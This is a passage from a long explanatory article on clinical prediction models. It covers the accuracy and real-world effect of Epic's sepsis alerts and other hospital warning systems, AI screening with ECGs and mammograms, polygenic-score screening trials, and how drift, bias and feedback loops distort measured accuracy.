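Hospitals already use alarms of this kind for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. One of the most widely used comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Its software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

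Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it went off in 18% of all stays. Among patients with sepsis, only 7% were flagged by the alert and had not promptly received antibiotics.

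Much of the gap came from how Epic defined the disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, even when they recognised it late. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most studies in the review had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

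Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The revised model performed better in a 2025 study of emergency department visits, in which Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original.

The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the alert caught 60% of the sepsis cases they studied. The last column counts every score above the threshold as an alert, including repeats for the same patient.

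| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from another hospital could give staff too many alerts or miss most patients with sepsis. The study left out people who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so if the alert misses all of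 them, it catches about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran the revised model without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. At a threshold of 9, chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, the alert would have caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold. The model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. That could justify a bedside check by a nurse, but hardly automatic antibiotics.

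Results also depend on whether an evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one, when each patient was judged by their highest score. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when repeated scores through the stay were each checked against what happened in the next eight hours. The second count is closer to what staff experience, because they receive alerts throughout the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

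These studies measured how well alerts predict, but an alert that predicts poorly may still prompt useful checks. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. With the scores visible, 1.21% of encounters ended in death in hospital, against an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was lower than expected. The study had no comparison group and covered only four months with visible scores, so a healthier mix of patients or other changes in care could explain some of the difference.

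## Whether acting on the warning helps patients

The study of Epic's scores in daily use had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the scores saved lives. Randomised trials can show this, but there are far fewer of them than studies of accuracy, and their results are more mixed.

### How an accurate warning can fail

Even a correct warning may not help patients when treatment is limited. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows up in a routine blood test, so alerts for it are usually right. But no drug reverses it, and doctors can do little beyond stopping harmful medicines and correcting fluids. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to have an alert shown to their doctors or to have no alert. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the other group.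 In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. Those hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that alerts are harmless.

Clinics can also run out of capacity for follow-up tests. The alarm in the previous section flagged 53,750 people in a million to reach 4,000 future cases. If clinics could test only 20,000 of the flagged people that year, and picked them without looking at their scores, they would reach about 1,500 of the 4,000 cases. The extra tests could also delay patients who already have symptoms.

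Patients can refuse the tests that follow a warning. In BARCODE1, a British study of prostate screening, 177 of the 745 men with a high genetic score chose to withdraw before having a scan and biopsy. A warning also adds nothing if the doctor has already acted, as doctors in Michigan often had before Epic's first sepsis model alerted them.

### Alerts for deterioration and sepsis in hospital

In a trial at four American hospitals, fewer patients died when staff could see warnings from CONCERN, software that learns from nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes, and the model turns those patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive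 care units to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more common, perhaps because staff moved worsening patients sooner.

The analysis followed each patient only until their first serious event, so it did not count deaths in intensive care after an unexpected transfer. The units with the icon had more of these transfers, so the analysis may have left out more of their deaths. The true benefit could be smaller than 35.6%.

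Alerts based on simple rules may also save lives. SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, tested an alert based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* explains that the alert first ran silently, then became visible to staff on five wards at a time, in random order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports the results for 60,055 patients. With the alert visible, patients were more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, and 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, after adjustment. But each ward's visible period came after its silent one, and the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the result depends on how well the adjustment removed the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic.

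Smaller trials have not settled whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the plausible range ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured it, patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average. The search for trials ended in June 2024, before SCREEN's results came out. SCREEN's estimate is close to the pooled one, so the earlier trials may have had too few patients to detect a modest benefit.

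Reviews of related systems show a similar gap between improvements in care and improvements in patients' outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. The systems improved some part of care in eight trials, such as how early staff recognised a problem, but reduced deaths in only two. For ordinary wards, *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) covers 18 studies, only two of them randomised. Cardiac arrests were 40% less common with alerts, based on two before-and-after studies. Deaths also fell, but this could have been due to chance.

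Before-and-after studies tend to overstate the benefit of alerts because hospital care often improves for other reasons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. At the three trusts that introduced sepsis screening tools, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had begun earlier, the fall remained at only two of the three.

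The response built into an alert can matter as much as the accuracy of its prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which a flag in the record also notified a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3 hours to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial that used a more accurate model (AUC 0.93), the wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, probably because staff there were already quick.

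### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms get used to dismissing alerts, a habit known as alert fatigue. The best measurements come from studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed such studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians at an American hospital overrode about 73% of medication alerts, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. So a high override rate partly reflects poor alerts. If only 11% of flagged patients have sepsis, a doctor who dismisses an alert will usually be right, which makes it easy to dismiss a correct alert too.

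Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. If the same pattern held for a GP who acted on half of all single reminders, the GP would act on only about 12% of them when five appeared together. A lifelong warning system with alarms for hundreds of diseases could easily produce five in one visit.

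It is harder to establish whether ignoring alerts causes deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, an American sepsis alert, in which death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 flagged ward patients in Korea. Doctors reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within a day, and 1.06% of that group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

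In both studies, doctors chose which alerts to act on, so the comparison was not randomised. They may, for example, have ignored alerts for patients who were already dying, which would make ignoring an alert look more dangerous than it is. The difference in the Korean study is also based on only about 46 cardiac arrests. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a randomised trial of such an alert in several Korean hospitals.

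### AI that reads routine tests

AI can also look for hidden disease in a test that a patient is having anyway. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a quick, cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, and AI can use it to detect signs of a weak heart muscle that doctors can't see. Yao and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams, caring for 22,641 adults, to see the AI's result or not. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the result and 1.6% of the others.

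The two groups had nearly the same number of heart scans, so the extra diagnoses came from better choices about whom to scan. But even with the alert, only about half of the patients the AI flagged had a scan. The trial did not test whether earlier diagnosis helped patients live longer, though effective drugs for a weak heart exist.

Lin and colleagues (2024) measured deaths in a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients. Their AI used the ECG to estimate the risk of dying and sent doctors a warning about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was largest among patients with a high-risk ECG, as expected if the warnings caused it. The patients were already in hospital, so staff could start closer monitoring at once. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson) describes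 the evidence on whether AI works in everyday heart care as inconsistent.

The largest trial in this group, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the mammograms first, and a second radiologist read only those scored as high risk. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group.

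More detected cancers can mean more overdiagnosis, so the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds is a better test. In results published in January 2026, 82 such cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 would have caused trouble later and some might never have done so, and longer follow-up will show how many.

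### Prostate screening by polygenic score

BARCODE1, reported in *Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer* (McHugh, Bancroft and colleagues, 2025), used a polygenic score to decide which men to screen. The researchers invited 40,292 men aged 55 to 69 through their GP practices. About 22% expressed interest, and 6,393 had their score calculated from 130 variants. The researchers offered the 745 men with scores in the top tenth an MRI scan and a biopsy, whatever their level of PSA, the blood protein doctors usually measure to look for prostate cancer.

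Of the 468 men who had the biopsy, 187 (40%) had cancer. By the researchers' criteria, 103 of these cancers were serious enough to need treatment. The usual British pathway of a PSA test followed by MRI would have missed 73 of those 103. The researchers also estimated that about 39 of the 187 cancers would never have caused symptoms.

BARCODE1 was not randomised, and no man with a lower score had a biopsy, so it can't show how much of the 40% came from the score and how much from taking biopsies of men in their sixties. Undetected prostate cancer is common at that age. In an American prevention trial published in 2003, which offered a biopsy after seven years to men without a diagnosis, about 24% of those on placebo were found to have cancer.

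*Comparison of Results from the BARCODE1 Study and Contemporary Prostate Cancer Screening* (Sud, McNeill and Vickers, 2025) compares BARCODE1's results with those of two randomised trials that began with a PSA test, Göteborg-2 in Sweden and ProScreen in Finland. The table shows the paper's figures per 10,000 men screened.

| | Göteborg-2 (PSA, then MRI) | ProScreen (PSA, further blood test, then MRI) | BARCODE1 (polygenic score) |
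|---|---|---|---|
| Men who had a biopsy | 386 | 338 | 704 |
| High-grade cancers found | 178 | 165 | 155 |
| Low-grade cancers found | 103 | 41 | 126 |

Per man, BARCODE1 took about twice as many biopsies as Göteborg-2 and found slightly fewer high-grade cancers. Sud and colleagues based BARCODE1's rates on 6,644 men. Counting only the 6,393 men whose scores the trial calculated would raise its high-grade figure only to 161. The comparison is rough because the trials enrolled different men and Göteborg-2 repeated its PSA tests.

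There are two reasons to expect a weak result from the score. It has an AUC of about 0.67, so the tenth of men with the highest scores includes only about 24% of future cases. It also predicts slow-growing and aggressive cancers about equally well, so focusing screening on men with high scores doesn't reduce the share of detected cancers that are harmless. Sud and colleagues conclude that doctors should not currently use such scores for prostate screening, and suggest developing scores that predict deaths from the disease instead.

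### Breast screening by combined risk

WISDOM, an American trial, had the comparison group that BARCODE1 lacked. In *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram every year or to a schedule based on their risk. They estimated risk from the sequences of nine genes, a polygenic score and a standard calculator that includes breast density. They advised the 2% of women at highest risk to have a scan every six months, alternating mammograms with MRI. They advised the next 8% to have a mammogram every year, and 63% to have one every two years. The remaining 27%, all in their forties, were advised to delay screening until they turned 50 or their risk rose.

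Over about five years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group developed cancers of stage IIB or later, which are usually large or have spread to lymph nodes. The trial aimed to show that risk-based screening was not much worse than annual screening, and the researchers had set the limit at 50 extra cases per 100,000 women a year. That limit was generous, since the annual group's total rate was 48. The risk-based group had 18 fewer cases per 100,000 women a year, and the plausible range, from 40 fewer to four more, was well within the limit.

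In the early years 45% to 60% of women followed their schedule, and later only 20% to 30% did. Low-risk women had more mammograms than the researchers advised, and women in the annual group had fewer, so the two groups' care became more alike. This makes it easier for a trial to find no added harm. It also helps explain why mammograms fell by only 8% and why biopsies, which the researchers had hoped to reduce, did not fall (1,029 in the risk-based group and 943 in the annual group).

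None of the 291 women at highest risk had a cancer of stage IIB or later. This could be due to chance, because at the rates seen in the trial they would have had about 19 invasive cancers, of which only two or three would normally be that advanced.

The trial doesn't show how much the genetic information added, because the risk-based schedule combined it with other information. The polygenic score changed the risk group of 10% to 14% of women. Sequencing may have mattered more for a few women. Among women with the most dangerous variants, 30% reported no family history of breast cancer, so questions about relatives would have missed them.

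WISDOM was too small to compare deaths, and 77% of its participants were non-Hispanic white women. It therefore supports a more limited change than Esserman suggests in saying that the findings "should transform clinical guidelines" (Fernandez, 2025, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*). A European trial, MyPeBS, is due to report in 2027.

### What people do when they learn their risk

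Mina lost weight after her warning, but trials suggest that many people would not. The Finnish project described earlier, which sent risk estimates to 3,177 biobank participants, included a randomised comparison. Half received their ten-year risks of type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease based on ordinary factors such as weight and blood pressure. The other half received estimates that also included a polygenic score. *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score* (Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups' habits about 80 days later.

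Exercise, alcohol consumption, and fruit and vegetable intake were almost the same in both groups. About 9% of each had sought medical advice because of their results. Both groups received a risk estimate, so the trial shows only that adding genetics made no difference. It also lost 62% of participants before the survey on habits and 87% before the question about medical advice. Still, Halmesvaara and colleagues note that most earlier randomised trials of polygenic scores found no clear effect either.

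The evidence on medicines is more hopeful. In MI-GENES, an American trial, Kullo and colleagues told 203 adults at intermediate risk of heart disease their risk, with or without a genetic score. After six months, 39% of those given the score were taking statins, compared with 22% of the others, and the group given the score had lower cholesterol. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* reports that a ten-year follow-up suggested this group also had fewer heart attacks and similar events, though the trial was too small to confirm this. In MI-GENES, a genetic counsellor explained the result and a doctor then discussed statins, whereas the Finns read theirs on a website. Taking a daily tablet is also easier than changing a diet.

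People at high genetic risk may gain more from statins. The same review describes an analysis of a community study and four randomised statin trials, covering 48,421 people. Statins cut coronary heart disease by 13% in people at low genetic risk, 29% at intermediate risk and 48% at high risk. The analysis used only 27 variants, so these figures may not apply to newer scores that use millions.

Even when an effective medicine is available, few high-risk people may take it. Drugs that block the effect of oestrogen lower the risk of breast cancer but can have unpleasant side effects. In WISDOM, the share of women at highest risk who took them rose from 5% to 10% after online advice and a call from a specialist.

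Learning about risk seems to cause little lasting distress. Hogben, Hainsworth and colleagues (2026), in *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, interviewed 18 men from BARCODE1, 14 of whom had high scores. Three described shock or strong emotion at first, but none felt they needed extra psychological support. The men also said the result had not changed how they looked after their health. All had volunteered for genetic testing, and those with high scores got a phone call from a nurse. Sending warnings to everyone, including people who had not asked for them, might cause more distress.

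### Trials of forecasts for many diseases

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a multi-disease forecasting model, such as Delphi-2M or Aladynoulli, in general practice. The planned trials cover heart disease and stroke, and include one in England, with Our Future Health, of a combined heart risk score. In Italy, Russo, Proto and colleagues plan to test the effect of telling people their polygenic risk (*Polygenic Risk Scores disclosure for cardiovascular prevention*, 2026).

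*Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* describes an Estonian trial that will randomly assign 2,700 people with high polygenic scores for coronary artery disease to a statin or to usual care, then compare heart attacks, strokes and similar events over five years. Because everyone in the trial has a high score, it can show whether statins help such people, but not whether finding them with a genetic test works better than using age and cholesterol.

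The benefit of such a test depends heavily on who is tested. *From polygenic risk to digital twins* cites a modelling study in which testing all British adults aged 40 to 75 would prevent one heart attack or similar event for every 5,750 people tested. Testing only those whose ordinary risk was between 5% and 10% would prevent one for every 340.

The closest evidence on screening for many diseases at once comes from general health checks, in which doctors examine people without symptoms for several illnesses and risk factors. These checks detected more disease, but Krogsbøll and colleagues (2019) reviewed trials with more than 250,000 participants and found no effect on total deaths, or on deaths from cancer or heart disease. Many of the trials began before statins existed, and none used a forecasting model to choose whom to examine, but the checks offered much of what a lifelong warning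 system would.

A trial of a multi-disease system would have to be large. Suppose 5% of patients would have a heart attack or stroke within five years, and the system prevented one in ten of these. A trial would need about 57,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, and more if it assigned whole GP practices instead of individuals. A health service could run the trial while introducing the system, by switching it on in a few practices at a time, in random order, as SCREEN did with hospital wards.

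## Why accuracy changes between places, groups and years

A health service planning such a trial would probably choose a model trained on other people's records. Shmatko and colleagues applied the version of Delphi-2M trained on British volunteers to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, without retraining it. They gave the model each person's diagnoses up to the start of 2016 and compared its forecasts with the new diagnoses of 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 on later British data.

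The drop in accuracy is small, especially since the Danish data had no entries for weight, smoking or alcohol, which the model normally uses. Diseases that were easy to forecast in Britain also tended to be easy in Denmark. But both countries have tax-funded health services that cover everyone, so a country like the United States would be a harder test. The AUC also doesn't show whether a Dane with a forecast of 10% really has a 10% risk.

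An average can also hide large differences within one hospital. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at new hospitals into those who resembled the training patients and those who did not. Performance was markedly worse for the second group in every case, and that group made up a substantial share of patients at three or more of the hospitals. If a model is wrong about 10% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones, a hospital where one patient in five is unfamiliar would measure an overall error rate of 14%, less than half the rate for its unfamiliar patients.

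### Patterns that come from data collection

Some patterns that Delphi-2M learned reflect gaps in UK Biobank's records more than participants' health. The diagnoses come from GP records, hospital admissions, cancer and death registers and participants' own reports, but some sources are missing for some people and periods. When a person's hospital data are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. A single hospital entry indicates that the person's hospital data are available, so the model raises its forecasts for all the diseases that hospitals usually record.

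For diseases found only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times as high, on average, in people who had any other hospital record as in people who had none. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), where hospitals diagnose 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact.

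England's single patient record could cause forecasting errors for millions of people. Adding hospital files to GP files may give them their first hospital entries in the data that a model uses. A model that has learned to link hospital entries with higher risk would then raise their forecasts for septicaemia and heart attacks, although their health had not changed.

UK Biobank recruited most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70. Because people had to be alive to join, the data contain no deaths before recruitment, which makes deadly diseases look rarer than they are. For example, a woman who died of breast cancer at 45 could not have joined at 55, so her case is missing from the data. UK Biobank also has little data on people over 80, and Shmatko and colleagues do not consider the model reliable at those ages.

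The missing deaths could also lead a model to learn that answering a question about smoking raises the risk of death, whatever the answer. This is because UK Biobank recorded weight, smoking and drinking when people joined, which is also when deaths begin to appear in the data. The researchers broke this false link by moving the dates of these entries at random, by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They note that this probably also weakened the model's estimates of the true effects of smoking and weight.

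*ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on the same biobank, involved a similar trade-off. Its developers filled gaps with values drawn at random from other participants, so that the model would learn as little as possible from the fact that a value was missing. But a randomly drawn blood pressure has no connection with the person's age or weight, and the developers acknowledge that their method may have weakened real signals.

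Volunteers also differ from other people. UK Biobank sent about 9.2 million invitations and about 5% of people accepted, according to *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (2026). Those who joined were healthier, better educated and better off than the general population. If a disease is one and a half times as common among people who don't volunteer, a 10% forecast based on volunteers should be 15% for them.

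### Unequal accuracy between groups

Shmatko and colleagues gave Delphi-2M no information about ethnicity or deprivation, yet its forecasts differed by both. Recorded disease was less common among white participants and more common in deprived areas, and the model reproduced these patterns from people's histories. Forecasts should show these differences if they are real, but if the differences partly reflect who gets tested, the forecasts will have the same bias.

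Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups develop kidney disease, and doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. A model trained on the diagnoses will estimate the risks as 9% and 6%. It will look perfectly calibrated in both groups when tested on more records of the same kind, so ordinary checks can't reveal the mistake. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) corrects for the missed diagnoses using UK Biobank participants' histories of kidney tests and the stage of the disease at diagnosis. The stage helps because if doctors usually find the disease late in one group, many others in that group probably have it without knowing.

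Some groups also have less complete records. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) covers two million men and two million women in UK health records. Blood pressure was missing for 42% of the men and 21% of the women, perhaps because GPs check women's blood pressure before prescribing the contraceptive pill. Cholesterol was missing for 83% of each group.

Incomplete records can make forecasts less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of American studies, describes an asthma model whose error rate was 35% higher for the poorest quarter of children than for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. Such gaps in accuracy are not inevitable, since another model in the review showed no meaningful differences by race or ethnicity.

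The amount of data doesn't fully explain these differences. In *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, a model trained on UK records forecast heart disease and stroke better in women (AUC 0.775) than in men (0.736), and this gap appeared in every ethnic and deprivation group. The model was slightly less accurate for Black men than for men overall.

### What it costs to correct the gaps

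One remedy is to set a separate alarm threshold for each group. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports the results for a model that screens for heart disease using survey answers instead of medical records. With one threshold for everyone, sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between racial and ethnic groups. Separate thresholds cut the gap to eight points and barely changed overall accuracy. But the gap in positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, grew from eight points to 16.

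Positive predictive value depends on how common a disease is. If the disease is more common in one group, no choice of thresholds can make sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all equal across groups unless the test is perfect. A health service therefore has to decide which inequality matters more.

Correcting for age in the same model involved a larger trade-off. Using a separate threshold for each age group reduced the sensitivity gap between the groups from 60 percentage points to seven, but overall specificity fell from 68% to 56%, or 125 more false alarms per 1,000 people without the disease.

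Other methods change the model itself. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) found that leaving out demographic information reduced bias but often made forecasts much less accurate. The researchers instead trained a model to limit differences in error between groups. It scored 0.8% on their measure of unequal errors by ethnicity, compared with 19.9% for a simpler version, and was still more accurate than the alternatives they tested.

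An update that improves a model overall can still reduce warnings for people whose records contain little data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), researchers added laboratory results to a model that ranks hospital visits by the chance of admission and raises an alert for the top 20%. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share flagged fell by between 72% and 80% in all five racial groups. Among these patients, the share flagged fell from 6.3% to 0.7% for those on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes.

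Keeping the old scores for patients without results hardly helped, because patients with results moved above them in the ranking. The gap closed only when the researchers changed how they drew up the alert list. Adding genomes or smartwatch data to a forecast could likewise cause people without those data to lose their place on the list.

### Drift

Drift is the loss of accuracy as patients, coding or treatment change after a model is trained. A well-documented case is the Care Assessment Needs model, used by the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. The model estimates a patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days, and several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth of patients as high risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) covers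 about 5.5 million patients a year, with outcomes from 2017 to 2021.

The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with little change until the Covid-19 pandemic. The fall meant about 18,000 more false alarms in the last year. One of the service's quality measures is the share of high-risk patients who see a palliative care team, which treats the symptoms of serious illness. Among the high-risk patients who saw one, the share of false alarms rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

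Most of the fall in positive predictive value came from a drop in the share of patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The top tenth contains the same proportion of patients however few fall ill, so when fewer do, more of that group are false alarms. In the first year the model caught 48.4% of cases. Had it caught the same share in the last year, the positive predictive value would have been 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues found. Some people probably also stayed away from hospital during the pandemic when they needed care, so not every extra "false alarm" was a healthy patient.

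Hospitals can look for drift in a model's inputs, its forecasts or patients' later health. In this case, 19 inputs had shifted, including clinic visits and telephone appointments, but removing them from the model didn't reduce the drift. The average forecast was 3.7% in both the first and last years, and the AUC stayed stable too. Only a comparison with outcomes, such as calibration or positive predictive value, showed the problem.

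Staff can make that comparison by keeping a running total of predicted minus observed cases. If a model predicts 37 cases per 1,000 patients and 30 occur, the total grows by seven with every 1,000 patients. Staff investigate once the total passes a level it would rarely reach by chance. However, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that outcomes may not be readily available and that many health systems lack the expertise for routine monitoring.

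Retraining on newer patients often helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared versions of an emergency department model over six years. The original version had an AUC of 0.875 and a version retrained every six months had 0.893. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites evidence that retraining on the full history is safer than retraining only on recent data.

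Emergency departments learn within hours whether a patient was admitted. But a model trained in 2026 to forecast heart attacks over ten years has complete outcomes only for patients who entered the data by 2016.

It may be possible to keep a model accurate for longer. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted suicide attempts from Boston hospital records that spanned the pandemic and a change in diagnosis codes. They fitted a separate model to each past period, combined these models into many mixtures, and kept the mixtures that still worked on recent patients. They then chose the model with the smallest worst-case error across those mixtures. It stayed more accurate over time than the alternatives. The method assumes that the future will resemble some blend of the past, so it could still fail if a wholly new treatment is introduced.

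### When successful prevention looks like an error

Measured accuracy can also drift because the model's warnings prevent illness. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people whose risk without treatment is 30%, and treatment halves it. Then 150 fall ill instead of 300. The forecast was right, but the records show a predicted risk of 30% and an observed rate of 15%. If 5% of another 9,000 people who were not flagged fall ill, treating the flagged group lowers the alarm's AUC from 0.66 to 0.58.

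Retraining on these records makes things worse. The new model estimates such people's risk at 15%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, it stops flagging them, doctors stop treating them and the number who fall ill rises back to 300. Women with Mina's history could lose their diet course this way because it worked for the women before them.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model raised the share of patients receiving an effective treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured positive predictive value was about 65% below the true one. They propose adding the prevented cases back:

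true predictive value = observed predictive value + (prevented cases / flagged people)

In the example, this gives 15% + 150/1,000 = 30%. The number of prevented cases has to be estimated from how well the treatment works and how many more people received it because of the model, and any error in that estimate makes the correction wrong too. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas a lifelong system would make thousands.

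A more reliable check is to hide the forecasts for some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a compromise that uses changes in the model or treatment threshold. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15%, a patient with a 12% risk would have been treated before the change but not after it, so researchers can compare similar patients from before and after.

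Another approach is to forecast a person's risk under a stated treatment plan, such as not taking statins. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend such models in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* because a forecast would then no longer look wrong when treatment prevented the predicted outcome. But these models need trial data, or records that capture every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

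### Self-fulfilling forecasts

The opposite case is harder to notice, because the model looks accurate while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is the main formal analysis. In its example, a hospital decides to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, keeping it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though they benefit most from it because their tumours respond better.

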